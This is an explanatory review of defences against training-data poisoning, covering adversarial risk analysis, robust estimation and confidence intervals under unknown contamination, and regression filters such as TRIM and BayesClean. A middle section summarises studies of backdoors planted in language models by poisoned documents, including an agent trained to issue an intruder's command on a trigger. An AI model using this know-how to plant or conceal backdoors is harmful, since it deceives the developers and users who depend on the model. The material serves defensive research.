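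In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a weaker assumption. In his Bayesian games, each player has a private type that determines their aims and beliefs. A strategy specifies what each type would do, and in equilibrium every type's choice is a best reply. The players share a prior over types, and this prior is common knowledge. Here, the attacker would have to know that the website considers every value of G from 0 to 2 equally likely. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, reject this assumption too. They also ask what a defender should do when a game has several equilibria, since the theory may not predict which one the opponent will play.

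ARA drops the shared prior and analyses the problem for only one side. The attacker needn't know or accept the defender's probabilities for G. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes the change using a decision diagram, in which the attacker's move, which a game theorist draws as a decision, becomes a chance event whose probabilities depend on the defence.

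The practical difference is sometimes small. If the attacker can see the filter, a Bayesian game with the same distribution for G gives the same attack probabilities and the same choice of filter, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the website operator's beliefs. The shared prior matters when the defence is hidden and the attacker has to guess them.

### The poisoning problem in symbols

Rios Insua and colleagues apply this reasoning to training data. Let T be the clean training set, a_T the attacker's change to it, and T′ = a_T(T) the set that the defender receives. After training on T′, the defender makes a decision y_D about a new case with inputs x, whose correct answer is y. If the attacker only poisons and leaves x alone, the best attack is the change a_T that maximises

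the sum over y_D of u_A(y_D, y, a_T) × p_A(y_D | x, a_T(T))

Here u_A is the attacker's utility, which includes the cost of making the change, and p_A is the attacker's own probability that the defender will decide y_D after training on the poisoned data.

The defender knows neither function and replaces them with random versions, U_A and P_A. For any given clean set T, the defender can then simulate the attacker:

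1. Draw one utility function from U_A and one set of beliefs from P_A.
2. Find the change to T that is best for an attacker with that utility and those beliefs.
3. Repeat many times and record how often each change comes out best.

The share of rounds in which a_T is the best change is an estimate of p(a_T | T), the probability that the attacker would make that change to the clean set T.

In this formulation the attacker knows x and y when poisoning the data. That suits a targeted attack, such as the developer's attempt to influence the decision on one house. A saboteur who wants the model to fail in general doesn't know which cases will come up, so the defender would have to average the utility over possible future cases.

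### Working back from the observed data

The defender sees T′ and needs to know which attack, if any, produced it. If a_T⁻¹(T′) is the clean set that remains after undoing the change a_T, Bayes' rule gives

p(a_T | T′) ∝ p(T) × p(a_T | T), where T = a_T⁻¹(T′)

An explanation of the training data is credible if the clean set it implies looks like honest data and an attacker starting from that set would have wanted to turn it into the data we observe.

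Suppose the website receives a Poisson-distributed number of honest reports each day, with an average of 10. Today it has 18 reports, and the lenient filter has caught nothing. The 18 could be all honest, 13 honest and 5 false, or 8 honest and 10 false. The probability of each explanation is proportional to the chance that the attacker makes that choice, times the chance that the filter catches nothing, times the Poisson probability of the honest count. These probabilities are about 1, 46 and 53 percent. If the strict filter had been in use, they would be about 4, 96 and 0 percent. The expected number of honest reports among the 18 is therefore about 10 under the lenient filter and 13 under the strict one.

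The hidden-label models also assign probabilities to such explanations, but the analyst usually chooses a smooth Beta distribution as the prior for the amount of poison. In ARA, the prior follows from the attacker's incentives. In this example, it allows only 0, 5 or 10 false reports and changes whenever the website changes its filter.

Finally, the defender chooses the decision that does best on average over the possible clean sets. If ψ_D(y_D | x, T) is the expected utility of y_D after training on T, the defender maximises

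the average of ψ_D(y_D | x, a_T⁻¹(T′)) over p(a_T | T′)

This can give a different answer from repairing the data once and using the result. Suppose the website opens an investigation whenever there is at least a 40 percent chance that more than 12 reports are honest. Under the lenient filter, that chance is 47 percent, so the website investigates. If it had undone only the most probable attack, it would have counted 8 honest reports and not investigated.

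### What the attacker expects the defender to do

The attacker's beliefs are harder to model than the attacker's aims. An attacker who can't see the filter has to guess which one is in place, and a clever attacker will guess by working out what the defender would choose. But the defender's choice depends on a forecast of the attack, so the defender has to model an attacker who is modelling the defender, and so on without end.

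Rios Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender lacks the information to continue. There the defender assigns a non-informative distribution, which favours no possibility over another, and works back up through the levels. The table shows this for the website, with G again uniform between 0 and 2, starting with an attacker who thinks the two filters are equally likely.

| What the attacker expects | Stays out, plants 5, plants 10 | Loss with lenient filter | Loss with strict filter |
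|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter, equally likely | 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Lenient | 6%, 44%, 50% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Strict | 21%, 79%, 0% | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The lenient filter is better against an attacker who has no idea which filter is in use. An attacker who follows that reasoning will expect the lenient filter, which makes the strict one better. An attacker who goes one step further will expect the strict filter, which makes the lenient one better again. The better choice keeps alternating with each further step, so the advice depends on how many steps the defender considers.

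One remedy is to assign probabilities to how deeply the attacker reasons. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the field, includes the opponent's type of strategic calculation among the things an analyst can hold beliefs about. If the three attackers in the table are equally likely, the expected loss is 4.2 with the lenient filter and 4.8 with the strict one, so the website should use the lenient filter. Choosing the probabilities still takes judgement, but that judgement is now explicit instead of hidden in an arbitrary stopping point.

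A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can also learn from the attacker's past moves. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a method for agents that learn by trial and error, in which the defender starts with several models of the opponent and gives more weight to those that predict its moves. If an attacker poisons a dataset only once, the defender has no earlier moves to learn from.

Gallego and colleagues stop the regress almost immediately. They assume that the attacker's estimate of the classifier's answer is roughly right and model it with a Beta distribution. The mean is the classifier's average answer over the original inputs that could plausibly have been changed into the altered one. The defender chooses the variance to reflect how poorly the attacker may understand the classifier.

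### Working versions for test-time attacks

Rios Insua and colleagues wrote down the poisoning equations in 2020 but did not apply them to a poisoned dataset. They say the final step, from p(a_T | T) to p(a_T | T′), depends on the problem, and illustrate it with ACRA and a spam filter trained on clean data. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, they again argue against assuming common knowledge and mention illustrations in supervised learning.

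ACRA handles only two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It also needs a classifier that models how the inputs in each class are distributed, which excludes many common methods. Gallego and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their method infers what an altered file originally looked like by drawing a file from the distribution of unaltered files, simulating how an attacker would disguise it, and keeping the draw only if the result matches the file received. The classifier then averages its answer over the kept draws.

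Exact matches are rare when files have many features, so the method also accepts close matches. In a test on malicious software described by 76 yes-or-no features, Gallego and colleagues compared only the 12 most informative features. The attacker could change one feature. The method classified the attacked files more accurately than an undefended model did, although the defender's beliefs were centred on the attacker's true utilities and probabilities.

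The matching procedure is too slow for images, so Gallego and colleagues account for attacks during training instead. They train a neural network on simulated attacks whose strength and number of steps vary at random, reflecting uncertainty about the attacker. The network can then classify new images in the ordinary way.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends the approach from classification to regression. It describes the attacker by a probability distribution over the altered inputs each original could become. A defender can use this distribution to infer the original when a suspicious input arrives, or to train the model to withstand likely attacks. Most of the paper's experiments test the training version because inferring originals takes so much memory and computing.

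All of these methods defend against test-time attacks and assume that the training data are clean. Naveiro and colleagues call extending such defences to poisoning "a natural next step", and suggest using their own attacks, which delete or duplicate records, to model the attacker. So far, the case for using ARA against poisoning rests on equations and on results for test-time attacks.

ARA researchers have studied other conflicts in which the defender can respond after an attack. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes a sequence in which the defender installs controls, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack, and the defender then recovers. Poisoning often has the same structure, because an organisation that discovers bad data can remove them and retrain. A defender who can recover easily has less reason to use a strict filter at the start.

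### The difficulty of inverting an attack on a dataset

The test-time methods are harder to apply to poisoning than the similar equations suggest. Every method that works backwards needs p(T) or an equivalent description of honest data. Gallego and colleagues estimate it from training data that they assume to be clean. A defender against poisoning cannot do that, because the attacker may have changed the training data. In the website example, the defender knew that the site normally receives 10 honest reports a day. A defender who had learned that figure from months of poisoned data would have mistaken some of the attacker's reports for normal traffic. Defenders therefore need an outside source of clean data, such as a small hand-checked sample.

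Arce and colleagues' method for suspicious inputs is hard to apply to poisoning for a related reason. It uses the training records as candidate originals and weights each by the probability that an attacker would turn it into the input observed. This works because a training set contains thousands of clean examples. Applying it to poisoning would require thousands of clean datasets, and most defenders have only one dataset, which may not be clean. Even for single inputs, Arce and colleagues point out that many realistic attacks have no formula for the weighting probability, and that the matching procedure works poorly as the number of features grows.

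There are also far more possible attacks. If an attacker may have changed one of a file's 76 yes-or-no features, there are 76 possible originals besides the file itself. With up to four changes, there are about 1.4 million. If an attacker may have added 10 records to a dataset that now contains 1,000, there are more than 10²³ ways to choose the 10 to remove.

Deletion is even harder to undo. Rios Insua and colleagues assume that the defender can recover the original data once the attack is known, but a defender who knows that someone deleted seven records still doesn't know what was in them. The defender would have to average over all their possible contents.

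Matching simulated datasets to the observed one fails for a similar reason. Even if each of 100 simulated records had a one in ten chance of matching its counterpart, the whole set would match only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The defender has to compare summaries instead, such as averages or the number of reports per account. A summary can help detect the attack only if the attack changes it.

Simulating the attacker also takes a lot of computation. The attacks that Naveiro and colleagues propose as an opponent model choose records through a series of small improvements, and each step needs new draws from the posterior. A defender who considers 1,000 draws of the attacker's aims and beliefs, 100 possible clean sets and 5 candidate defences has 500,000 attack problems to solve. At 200 steps each, that means computing 100 million posteriors, which would take a single machine about 190 years at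 one minute per posterior.

Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, use augmented probability simulation to reduce the computation that ARA requires. The defender simulates defences, attacks and outcomes together instead of calculating each defence's average utility separately. Each combination is drawn with a probability proportional to its ordinary probability times its utility. Each defence then appears in proportion to its expected utility, so the most frequent one is the best. Camacho and colleagues apply the technique to a disinformation conflict. It would save a defender against poisoning many separate calculations, but each simulated attack would still require new posteriors.

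A defender who only wants to choose a defence before the data arrive can avoid the inversion. As in the choice between the lenient and strict filters, the defender must forecast the attack under each defence but doesn't need to explain a particular dataset. The same approach could help to set the power γ in a density-power posterior or the number of records that TRIM discards. The defender would still need some clean data, or a trustworthy model of them, to simulate from. With two candidate defences, 100 draws of the attacker's aims and beliefs, and 10 simulated clean sets, the number of attack problems falls from 500,000 to 2,000. A thousand machines could solve them in about seven hours, with the same steps and timings as before.

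## Does the defender have to know how much data is corrupted?

A defender who doesn't know ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupted, can estimate nearly as well as one who does, but will find it much harder to state how far off the estimate could be. For some attacks on language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the data.

### Estimating without knowing ε

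The median achieves the best possible order of error, 1/√n + ε, without using ε, where n is the number of samples and ε is the share that is corrupted. Most filters for data with many features, however, need an upper bound on ε. The estimate can be arbitrarily wrong if that bound is below the true share, and the guarantee is weaker than necessary if the bound is far above it.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general remedy, a form of the method Oleg Lepski developed in the early 1990s for other estimation problems. The defender runs the same robust procedure with several caps and records the range each run guarantees. The table shows a made-up example.

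| Cap | Estimate | Guaranteed error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| 2.5% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

The defender starts from the largest cap and moves down while all the ranges so far share a point. Here the first three overlap and the fourth does not, so the defender reports a value in all three, such as 0.02.

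Suppose that 5 percent of the records are bad. The guarantees for the top three rows then hold, so the true value lies in all three ranges, as does the reported value. Two points in the 5 percent range are at most 0.20 apart, so the error is at most twice the 0.10 that a defender who knew ε could guarantee. Jain and colleagues prove that no way of combining the estimates can guarantee a factor below 2. A simpler version, which only compares the estimates in pairs, has a factor of 3. The extra computation is modest, since repeatedly halving the cap from 40 percent to below 0.1 percent takes ten runs.

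To use the method, the defender must know the guaranteed error for each cap, which usually depends on how much clean data vary. Jain and colleagues show that if both ε and the spread are unknown, no procedure can do as well as a defender who knew one of them could. The insurer who could not tell large genuine claims from fraud had the same problem. Their theorem also covers only estimating distributions and their parameters. They leave regression and gradient-based training as open problems, so the result does not remove the need to choose settings for TRIM or SEVER.

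### Why the accuracy is harder to state

In the example, the reported 0.02 is within 0.20 of the truth if 5 percent of the records are bad. But the same four estimates could come from data in which 15 percent are bad. In that case only the first row's guarantee holds, and the truth could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, make the general point that Lepski's method selects a good estimate without measuring that estimate's error.

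Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out what this costs for the mean of normal data with a known standard deviation of 1. They require an interval to contain the true mean with, say, 95 percent probability, whatever the contaminating distribution Q. If the defender knows ε, the shortest such interval has a length of order

1/√n + ε

If the defender knows only that ε is at most 5 percent, the order becomes

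1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

With a million records and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, these come to about 0.01 and 0.74.

The interval is long because it has to allow for contamination even when there is none. Suppose that a million records are all clean and come from N(0,1). Almost the same data could arise if the true mean were 0.01 and 5 percent of the records were poison placed to hide this. Poison can add to the curve but not lower it, so it could hide the difference except where 95 percent of the N(0.01,1) curve lies above the N(0,1) curve. That happens only beyond about 5.1 standard deviations, where a million clean records would include about 0.15 of a record on average. The data therefore can't rule out a true mean of 0.01, and a valid interval has to include it. The ordinary interval for a million clean records is only ±0.002.

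To rule out smaller shifts, the defender has to look further into the tail, where records are extremely rare. Getting back to ±0.002 would take more than 10¹⁴⁰ records. Luo and Gao conclude that an analyst who merely suspects contamination needs exponentially more data, even if the data is clean.

However, 0.74 overstates the problem at ordinary sample sizes, because the omitted constants depend on the cap. With a million records and a trusted cap of 5 percent, the median ±0.07 is a valid interval. A more detailed formula from Luo and Gao that includes the cap gives about 0.05 instead of 0.74. A defender who doesn't know ε can still report a useful interval, but collecting more data will hardly shorten it.

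The problem is worse for distributions with heavier tails. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre, and 5 percent poison can perfectly hide a small shift in it, so even with unlimited clean data, a valid interval must extend at least 0.051 on either side of the centre. The same kind of limit applies to Student-t data.

Deletion has a similar effect on normal data. An adversary who can remove probability as well as add it can make a normal distribution centred at 0.125 look exactly like one centred at 0 by changing 5 percent of it. The interval must therefore extend at least 0.125 on either side, which is also the furthest such an adversary can move the median. In large samples, a defender who fears deletion can do no better than to assume that corruption has reached the cap.

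### Proportions, regression and many features

*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) provides the simplest example. Suppose 10 percent of a very large set of product reviews report a fault. All the reviews could be genuine, or those 10 percent could be fake and honest customers might never report faults. A defender who can't rule out either possibility must report an interval for the rate at which honest customers report faults that includes both 0 and 0.1, however many reviews there are.

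Not knowing how much data is corrupted matters little if no review reports a fault. An attacker who can only add reviews cannot hide honest complaints, so with 1,000 reviews and ε below one half, an interval from 0 to about 0.015 is valid. Not knowing matters more for networks. Cho and colleagues considered estimating how densely a network is connected when some of its members are fake and can have any connections. In that setting, the interval cannot shrink as the share of fake members falls.

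In one kind of regression, a defender who doesn't know ε can do almost as well as one who does. Xie and colleagues assume that only the responses are contaminated and that the errors are independent of the inputs. Prediction errors at the true slope should then show no trend with the inputs, even if some are very large. For each candidate slope, the defender can cap each prediction error, multiply it by the input, and average the results. The interval consists of the slopes for which this average is close enough to zero, and the cutoff does not depend on ε. With half of the responses contaminated, the interval is only about twice as long as with clean data.

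This assumption suits accidental errors, such as typing mistakes in a column of responses. A poisoner who looks at the inputs before choosing which responses to change violates it, and one who also changes the inputs makes an error of order ε unavoidable again.

With many features, not knowing ε also makes the computation harder. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, prove that the best confidence region for a mean with d coordinates has a diameter of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). Their practical algorithm adds a term of order 1/√m to the diameter, and the records and time it needs grow roughly as d to the power m. With 1,000 features and m = 4, that is about a trillion records. They also give evidence that no algorithm in a broad class can do much better. Estimating the mean itself does not become comparably harder, because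 fast algorithms reach the best rate without knowing ε.

### Does a prior on ε avoid the cost?

Hidden-label models and Hölder–Bayes put a prior on ε and average over it, so they can give short intervals without the analyst having to choose a single value of ε. In the review example, suppose the analyst assumes that every fake review reports a fault, gives the honest fault rate a flat prior, and gives ε a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1 percent. With unlimited data, the honest fault rate then has a 95 percent posterior probability of being between 0.072 and 0.1.

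That interval is much shorter than the range from 0 to 0.1, but the extra precision comes entirely from the prior. If honest customers never report faults and 10 percent of the reviews are fake, the interval misses the true rate of 0, and more reviews will not correct it.

A Bayesian can reply that this failure occurs only in a case the analyst had good reason to dismiss, since the probability under the prior that ε would be 10 percent or more was about 1 in 34,000. Averaged over the prior, 95 percent intervals contain the truth 95 percent of the time. The worst-case interval also relies on an outside judgement, because nothing in the reviews establishes a cap on ε. A defender who always reports the widest defensible interval may also be unable to make any decision.

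The reply is convincing when the prior rests on evidence, such as audits or limits on what each account can submit. It is weaker when the analyst chose the prior for convenience, because the poisoner chooses ε. An attacker who learns that the defender considers 10 percent corruption practically impossible has a reason to corrupt that much.

Evidence about the maximum share of corrupted records can help the defender more than additional records. Luo and Gao show that a defender who doesn't know the true share, ε, can do as well, in order of magnitude, as one who does, provided they can trust a cap on ε that is either about 1/√n or only about 1/√n above ε, where n is the number of records. For a million records, 1/√n is 0.1 percent, or 1,000 bad records.

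### When the number of poisoned documents matters

All these results measure poison by its share of the data, as did early work on poisoning large language models. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. Three of their four attacks still had measurable effects after the usual later training in helpfulness and safety. One of these, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, needed only 0.001 percent. But every model learned from the same 100 billion tokens (word fragments), so each percentage also corresponded to a fixed amount of poison, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the amount mattered.

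Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. The two smallest sizes also had runs with half and twice as many tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

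The rise was over 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If the percentage had determined success, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

A backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German gave similar results. The results were also similar for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples an attacker needed to implant a backdoor.

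These results don't contradict the theorems about ε, which concern a model's error over the data as a whole. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger never appears in clean text, the contamination fraction is 100 percent among the tiny share of training documents that contain it and zero among the rest, however much clean text there is.

A cap that is a small percentage of the training data can therefore still be too loose. A limit of 0.1 percent on 260 billion tokens allows about 155,000 documents of the size that Souly and colleagues used, more than 600 times the 250 that worked. However, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a comment planted on a web page has only a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the final corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000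 pages to place 250 documents.

### Limits of the fixed-number result

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours. They did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic later training, though they found that continued training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step raised the number an attack needed. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current commercial model.

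In the closest test from 2026 (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*), Hu, Hu and colleagues studied a harder behaviour. The poison was meant to make a software agent issue an intruder's command when it met a trigger, and they measured success after all later training was complete. For a rare trigger, the table shows the share of prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

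| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With a more ordinary trigger, 250 documents also had no effect at any of the three sizes, so the number that worked for gibberish does not work for every behaviour.

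The table can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this attack. The same 50,000 documents affected the middle model far more than the largest, which we would expect if dilution weakened the poison. But each figure comes from a single training run. When Hu and colleagues repeated the largest model's training three times at a higher poison rate, the attack's success rate ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent, so chance could explain much of the difference.

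Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested under other names or none, the model answered in German on 72 percent of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

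The likely explanation is that the model learns to link German answers to the name by contrasting poisoned lists with clean ones. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appear together, so nothing in those lists alone ties the German answers to the name in particular. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59 percent with 30 percent poison and fell to zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned. Neither the number of poisoned lists nor their share predicts this result by itself. Because fully poisoned data produced no German answers, a defender who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may find nothing wrong.

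### General damage and the fraction

A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything is in a different position, because the damage has to show up on ordinary inputs, where clean data compete with the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models in matched pairs and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was close to a power law,

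Cεᵃ

where the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

The fractional exponent is surprising because a standard argument leads to a = 2. A small share of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of that distance, which gives ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any sufficiently smooth training problem.

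Halder and colleagues then construct a regression problem that doesn't follow the ε² rule. Its clean data have heavy tails, so rare extreme examples carry useful information, and the analyst cuts off extreme values to limit the poison. A higher cut-off keeps more of that information but gives the poison more influence. When the cut-off balances these two effects, damage grows as a fractional power of the amount of poison. With a tail parameter of 3, for example, the exponent is 0.6 if the number of features grows in step with the number of records, and 1.33 if data are plentiful. Halving the poison cuts the damage by 34 percent in the first case and by 60 percent in the second, compared with 75 percent under the ε² rule. They present the link between this model and real language models as a hypothesis.

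The evidence that the poisoned fraction ε is the right measure is also incomplete. When models are trained on the same number of tokens, the number of poisoned tokens is proportional to ε, so a power law in one is also a power law in the other. The drift during training shows that ε alone does not determine the damage.

### Experiments that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep model size fixed and vary the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text independently. It would measure the response to the trigger and the loss on clean text, and repeat each setting several times. If backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents, their success rate should stay the same as clean text is added. If general damage depends on the poisoned fraction, the loss should stay the same when poisoned and clean text increase in proportion. Souly and colleagues tested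 this for backdoors by training on half and double the usual amount of text, but only over a fourfold range, for two small models and one simple behaviour. For the command-issuing backdoor, several runs with 2,500, 50,000 and 500,000 poisoned documents, each combined with different amounts of clean text, would show whether dilution explains the weak result for the largest model.

Experiments should also vary the trigger and the clean text. If rare triggers work because clean text never contains them, an attacker who uses a common phrase should need more documents as the clean text grows, since some of it will contain the phrase followed by normal behaviour. Adding clean text that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger would test whether the contrast effect also occurs in pretraining.

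## Can deliberate poison be told apart from clean data?

A defender who knows how much of the data is bad still doesn't know which records to distrust. Filters, robust likelihoods and hidden-label models all treat records that fit badly as suspect, so they depend on bad data looking unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe defenders' argument for this assumption in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The argument is that poison resembling clean data should hardly change the model, so an attacker who wants to do damage has to plant records that stand out.

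The argument is roughly right for the mean of normal data, where an attacker who controls 10 percent of the records and keeps them inconspicuous can move the robust posteriors described earlier by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The argument fails for some classifiers and regressions, for decisions that were already close, and for hidden triggers.

### Outlier filters and coordinated poison

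Koh and colleagues tested five common filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5 percent of every class. Two measured distance from the centre of the class. The other three looked for records far from their nearest neighbours, records that a trained model predicted badly, and records that broke the main pattern of correlations in the data. The filters stopped older attacks, whose designers had ignored defences. But attacks designed with the filters in mind, using 3 percent poison, raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3 to 24 percent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 percent.

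The filters failed because they judged records one at a time, while the attacker had planned the poisoned records together. Poisoned records placed close together are each other's near neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour filter does not flag them. A filter based on prediction errors can also miss them, because the model that computes the errors was trained on the poison and may predict it well. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit independent errors, such as natural noise. They also found that stronger regularisation, which limits the effect of any single record, can make a model more vulnerable, because the model is less able to fit the few poisoned records closely.

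These attackers knew the clean data, the training procedure and even the test set. The filters were also purely statistical, so a person reading the poisoned emails might have noticed something strange. Some data also resist such attacks at low poisoning rates, as the handwritten digits did in Steinhardt and colleagues' tests.

### Stealthy poisoning of regression

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested regression defences against attackers who accept doing less damage to avoid detection. Their paper, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, covers four datasets. One of the defences, DUTI, also receives a small set of trusted records.

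| What the model predicts | Training records | Inputs | Trusted records for DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates on loans | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

The share of poison rose in seven steps from zero to 45 percent, and each result is an average over ten random splits of the data. The highest rates are well above the 20 percent that Jagielski and colleagues consider realistic for crowdsourcing, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have industrial sensors in mind. A company may buy all its sensors from a few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one sensor can compromise many with little extra effort. Such an attacker can use a lot of poison and make each record only slightly wrong.

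A single setting, α, controlled how the attacker weighed damage against stealth. At α = 1 the attacker cared only about damage, and at α = 0.1 almost only about stealth. The main measure was the percentage by which a defence reduced test error relative to an undefended model, so a negative figure meant that the defence increased the error.

Against attackers who ignored stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15 percent of the data was poisoned, and above that they increased the error. Against the stealthiest attackers, most defences did more harm than good. Huber regression did badly on every dataset except appliances. TRIM and SEVER usually worked at low poisoning rates but did worse at high ones. The pattern was similar for small neural networks trained on the loan and heart data, though on the loan data the defences did even worse than they had with linear regression.

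TRIM's failure has a simple explanation. Its method works only if poisoned records have larger prediction errors than clean ones. Enough poison reverses this by pulling the model towards itself. Suppose the clean data follow N(0,1), a share ε of the records sits at c, and the analyst estimates the mean. The estimate is then εc. The average squared distance from it is 1 + ε²c² for clean records and (1 − ε)²c² for poisoned ones, so the poison fits better than the clean data whenever

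c < 1/√(1 − 2ε)

With 10 percent poison, the limit is 1.12 and the poison can move the mean by only 0.11 before it fits worse than the clean records. With 40 percent, the limit is 2.24 and the shift can reach 0.89. A filter that removes the worst-fitting records will then mostly remove clean ones.

The experiment's setup also put the defences at a disadvantage. TRIM, SEVER, DUTI and Proda each rejected 40 percent of the records, whatever the true amount of poison. If 10 percent of the data is bad, rejecting 40 percent means losing at least a third of the good records. The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage to an undefended model, so removing their poison could help only a little, while the defences still discarded many good records. The negative results at low poisoning rates are therefore partly due to a bad guess of ε. That guess doesn't explain the failures of Huber regression,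 which rejects no records, or the failures at rates close to 40 percent.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, BayesClean, needs no preset share of bad data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression to all the records and infers the noise level along with the coefficients. For a record with inputs x, the model then gives a predicted response and a predictive variance:

predictive variance = estimated noise variance + uncertainty about the fitted line at x

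On clean data, the second term shrinks as records accumulate. Poison that conflicts with the clean data keeps the first term large, because the line can't fit both groups. BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 predictive standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. It uses the same thresholds for every dataset and every rate of poisoning. In the experiments, nobody inspected the flagged records, and BayesClean rejected them too.

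BayesClean roughly matched the other defences when there was little poison and the attacker ignored stealth. It beat most of them once more than about 20 to 30 percent of the data was poisoned, including when the attacker was stealthy. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they made up around 24 percent of the data, even though it was given their exact number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30 percent. DUTI did well except on the house-price data, where it had only eight trusted records. With neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases but sometimes did worse than no defence.

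The settings do not replace the preset fraction as fully as they appear to. If errors in clean records are normally distributed and the accepted interval extends half a standard deviation on either side of the prediction, the interval contains only about 38 percent of clean records. A defender would therefore discard most of the data even if none of it were poisoned.

A narrow interval is also centred on a prediction that the poison has already shifted. Suppose 10 percent of the records have the value 3 and the rest follow N(0,1). The mean is 0.3 and the estimated standard deviation is about 1.3. Keeping only the records within half a standard deviation of the mean removes all the poison but lowers the estimate only to 0.26. Keeping the flagged records too would still exclude the poison and would lower the estimate to 0.07. But a wider interval would let in more of the stealthy poison that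 BayesClean is meant to stop.

More importantly, the experiments didn't test BayesClean against an adaptive attacker, because the attacks targeted an undefended regression. An adaptive attacker would know where the boundaries lie and could influence them, since the noise estimate comes from the poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also scaled the data using the mean and standard deviation of the clean records, which a real defender wouldn't have. They leave poisoned scaling to future work.

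### Deletion leaves no odd record to find

BayesClean can examine poisoned records, but it can't examine records that an attacker has deleted. Naveiro and colleagues give two examples of such deletion, and in both the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood.

In one example, a regulator uses 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse to decide whether frequently flooded land contains more zinc. On the full data, the estimated effect of frequent flooding is 0.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples, 13 percent of the total, reduces the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The regulator would then reasonably conclude that there is no clear evidence of an effect.

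It would be hard to guess which samples were missing, because they came from sites all along the river, some often flooded and some not, and didn't simply have the most extreme values. Naveiro and colleagues also tried deleting the 20 sites that individually gave the most support to a flooding effect. This changed the estimate much less, because choosing sites one at a time doesn't account for how they interact through the other variables and the spatial part of the model.

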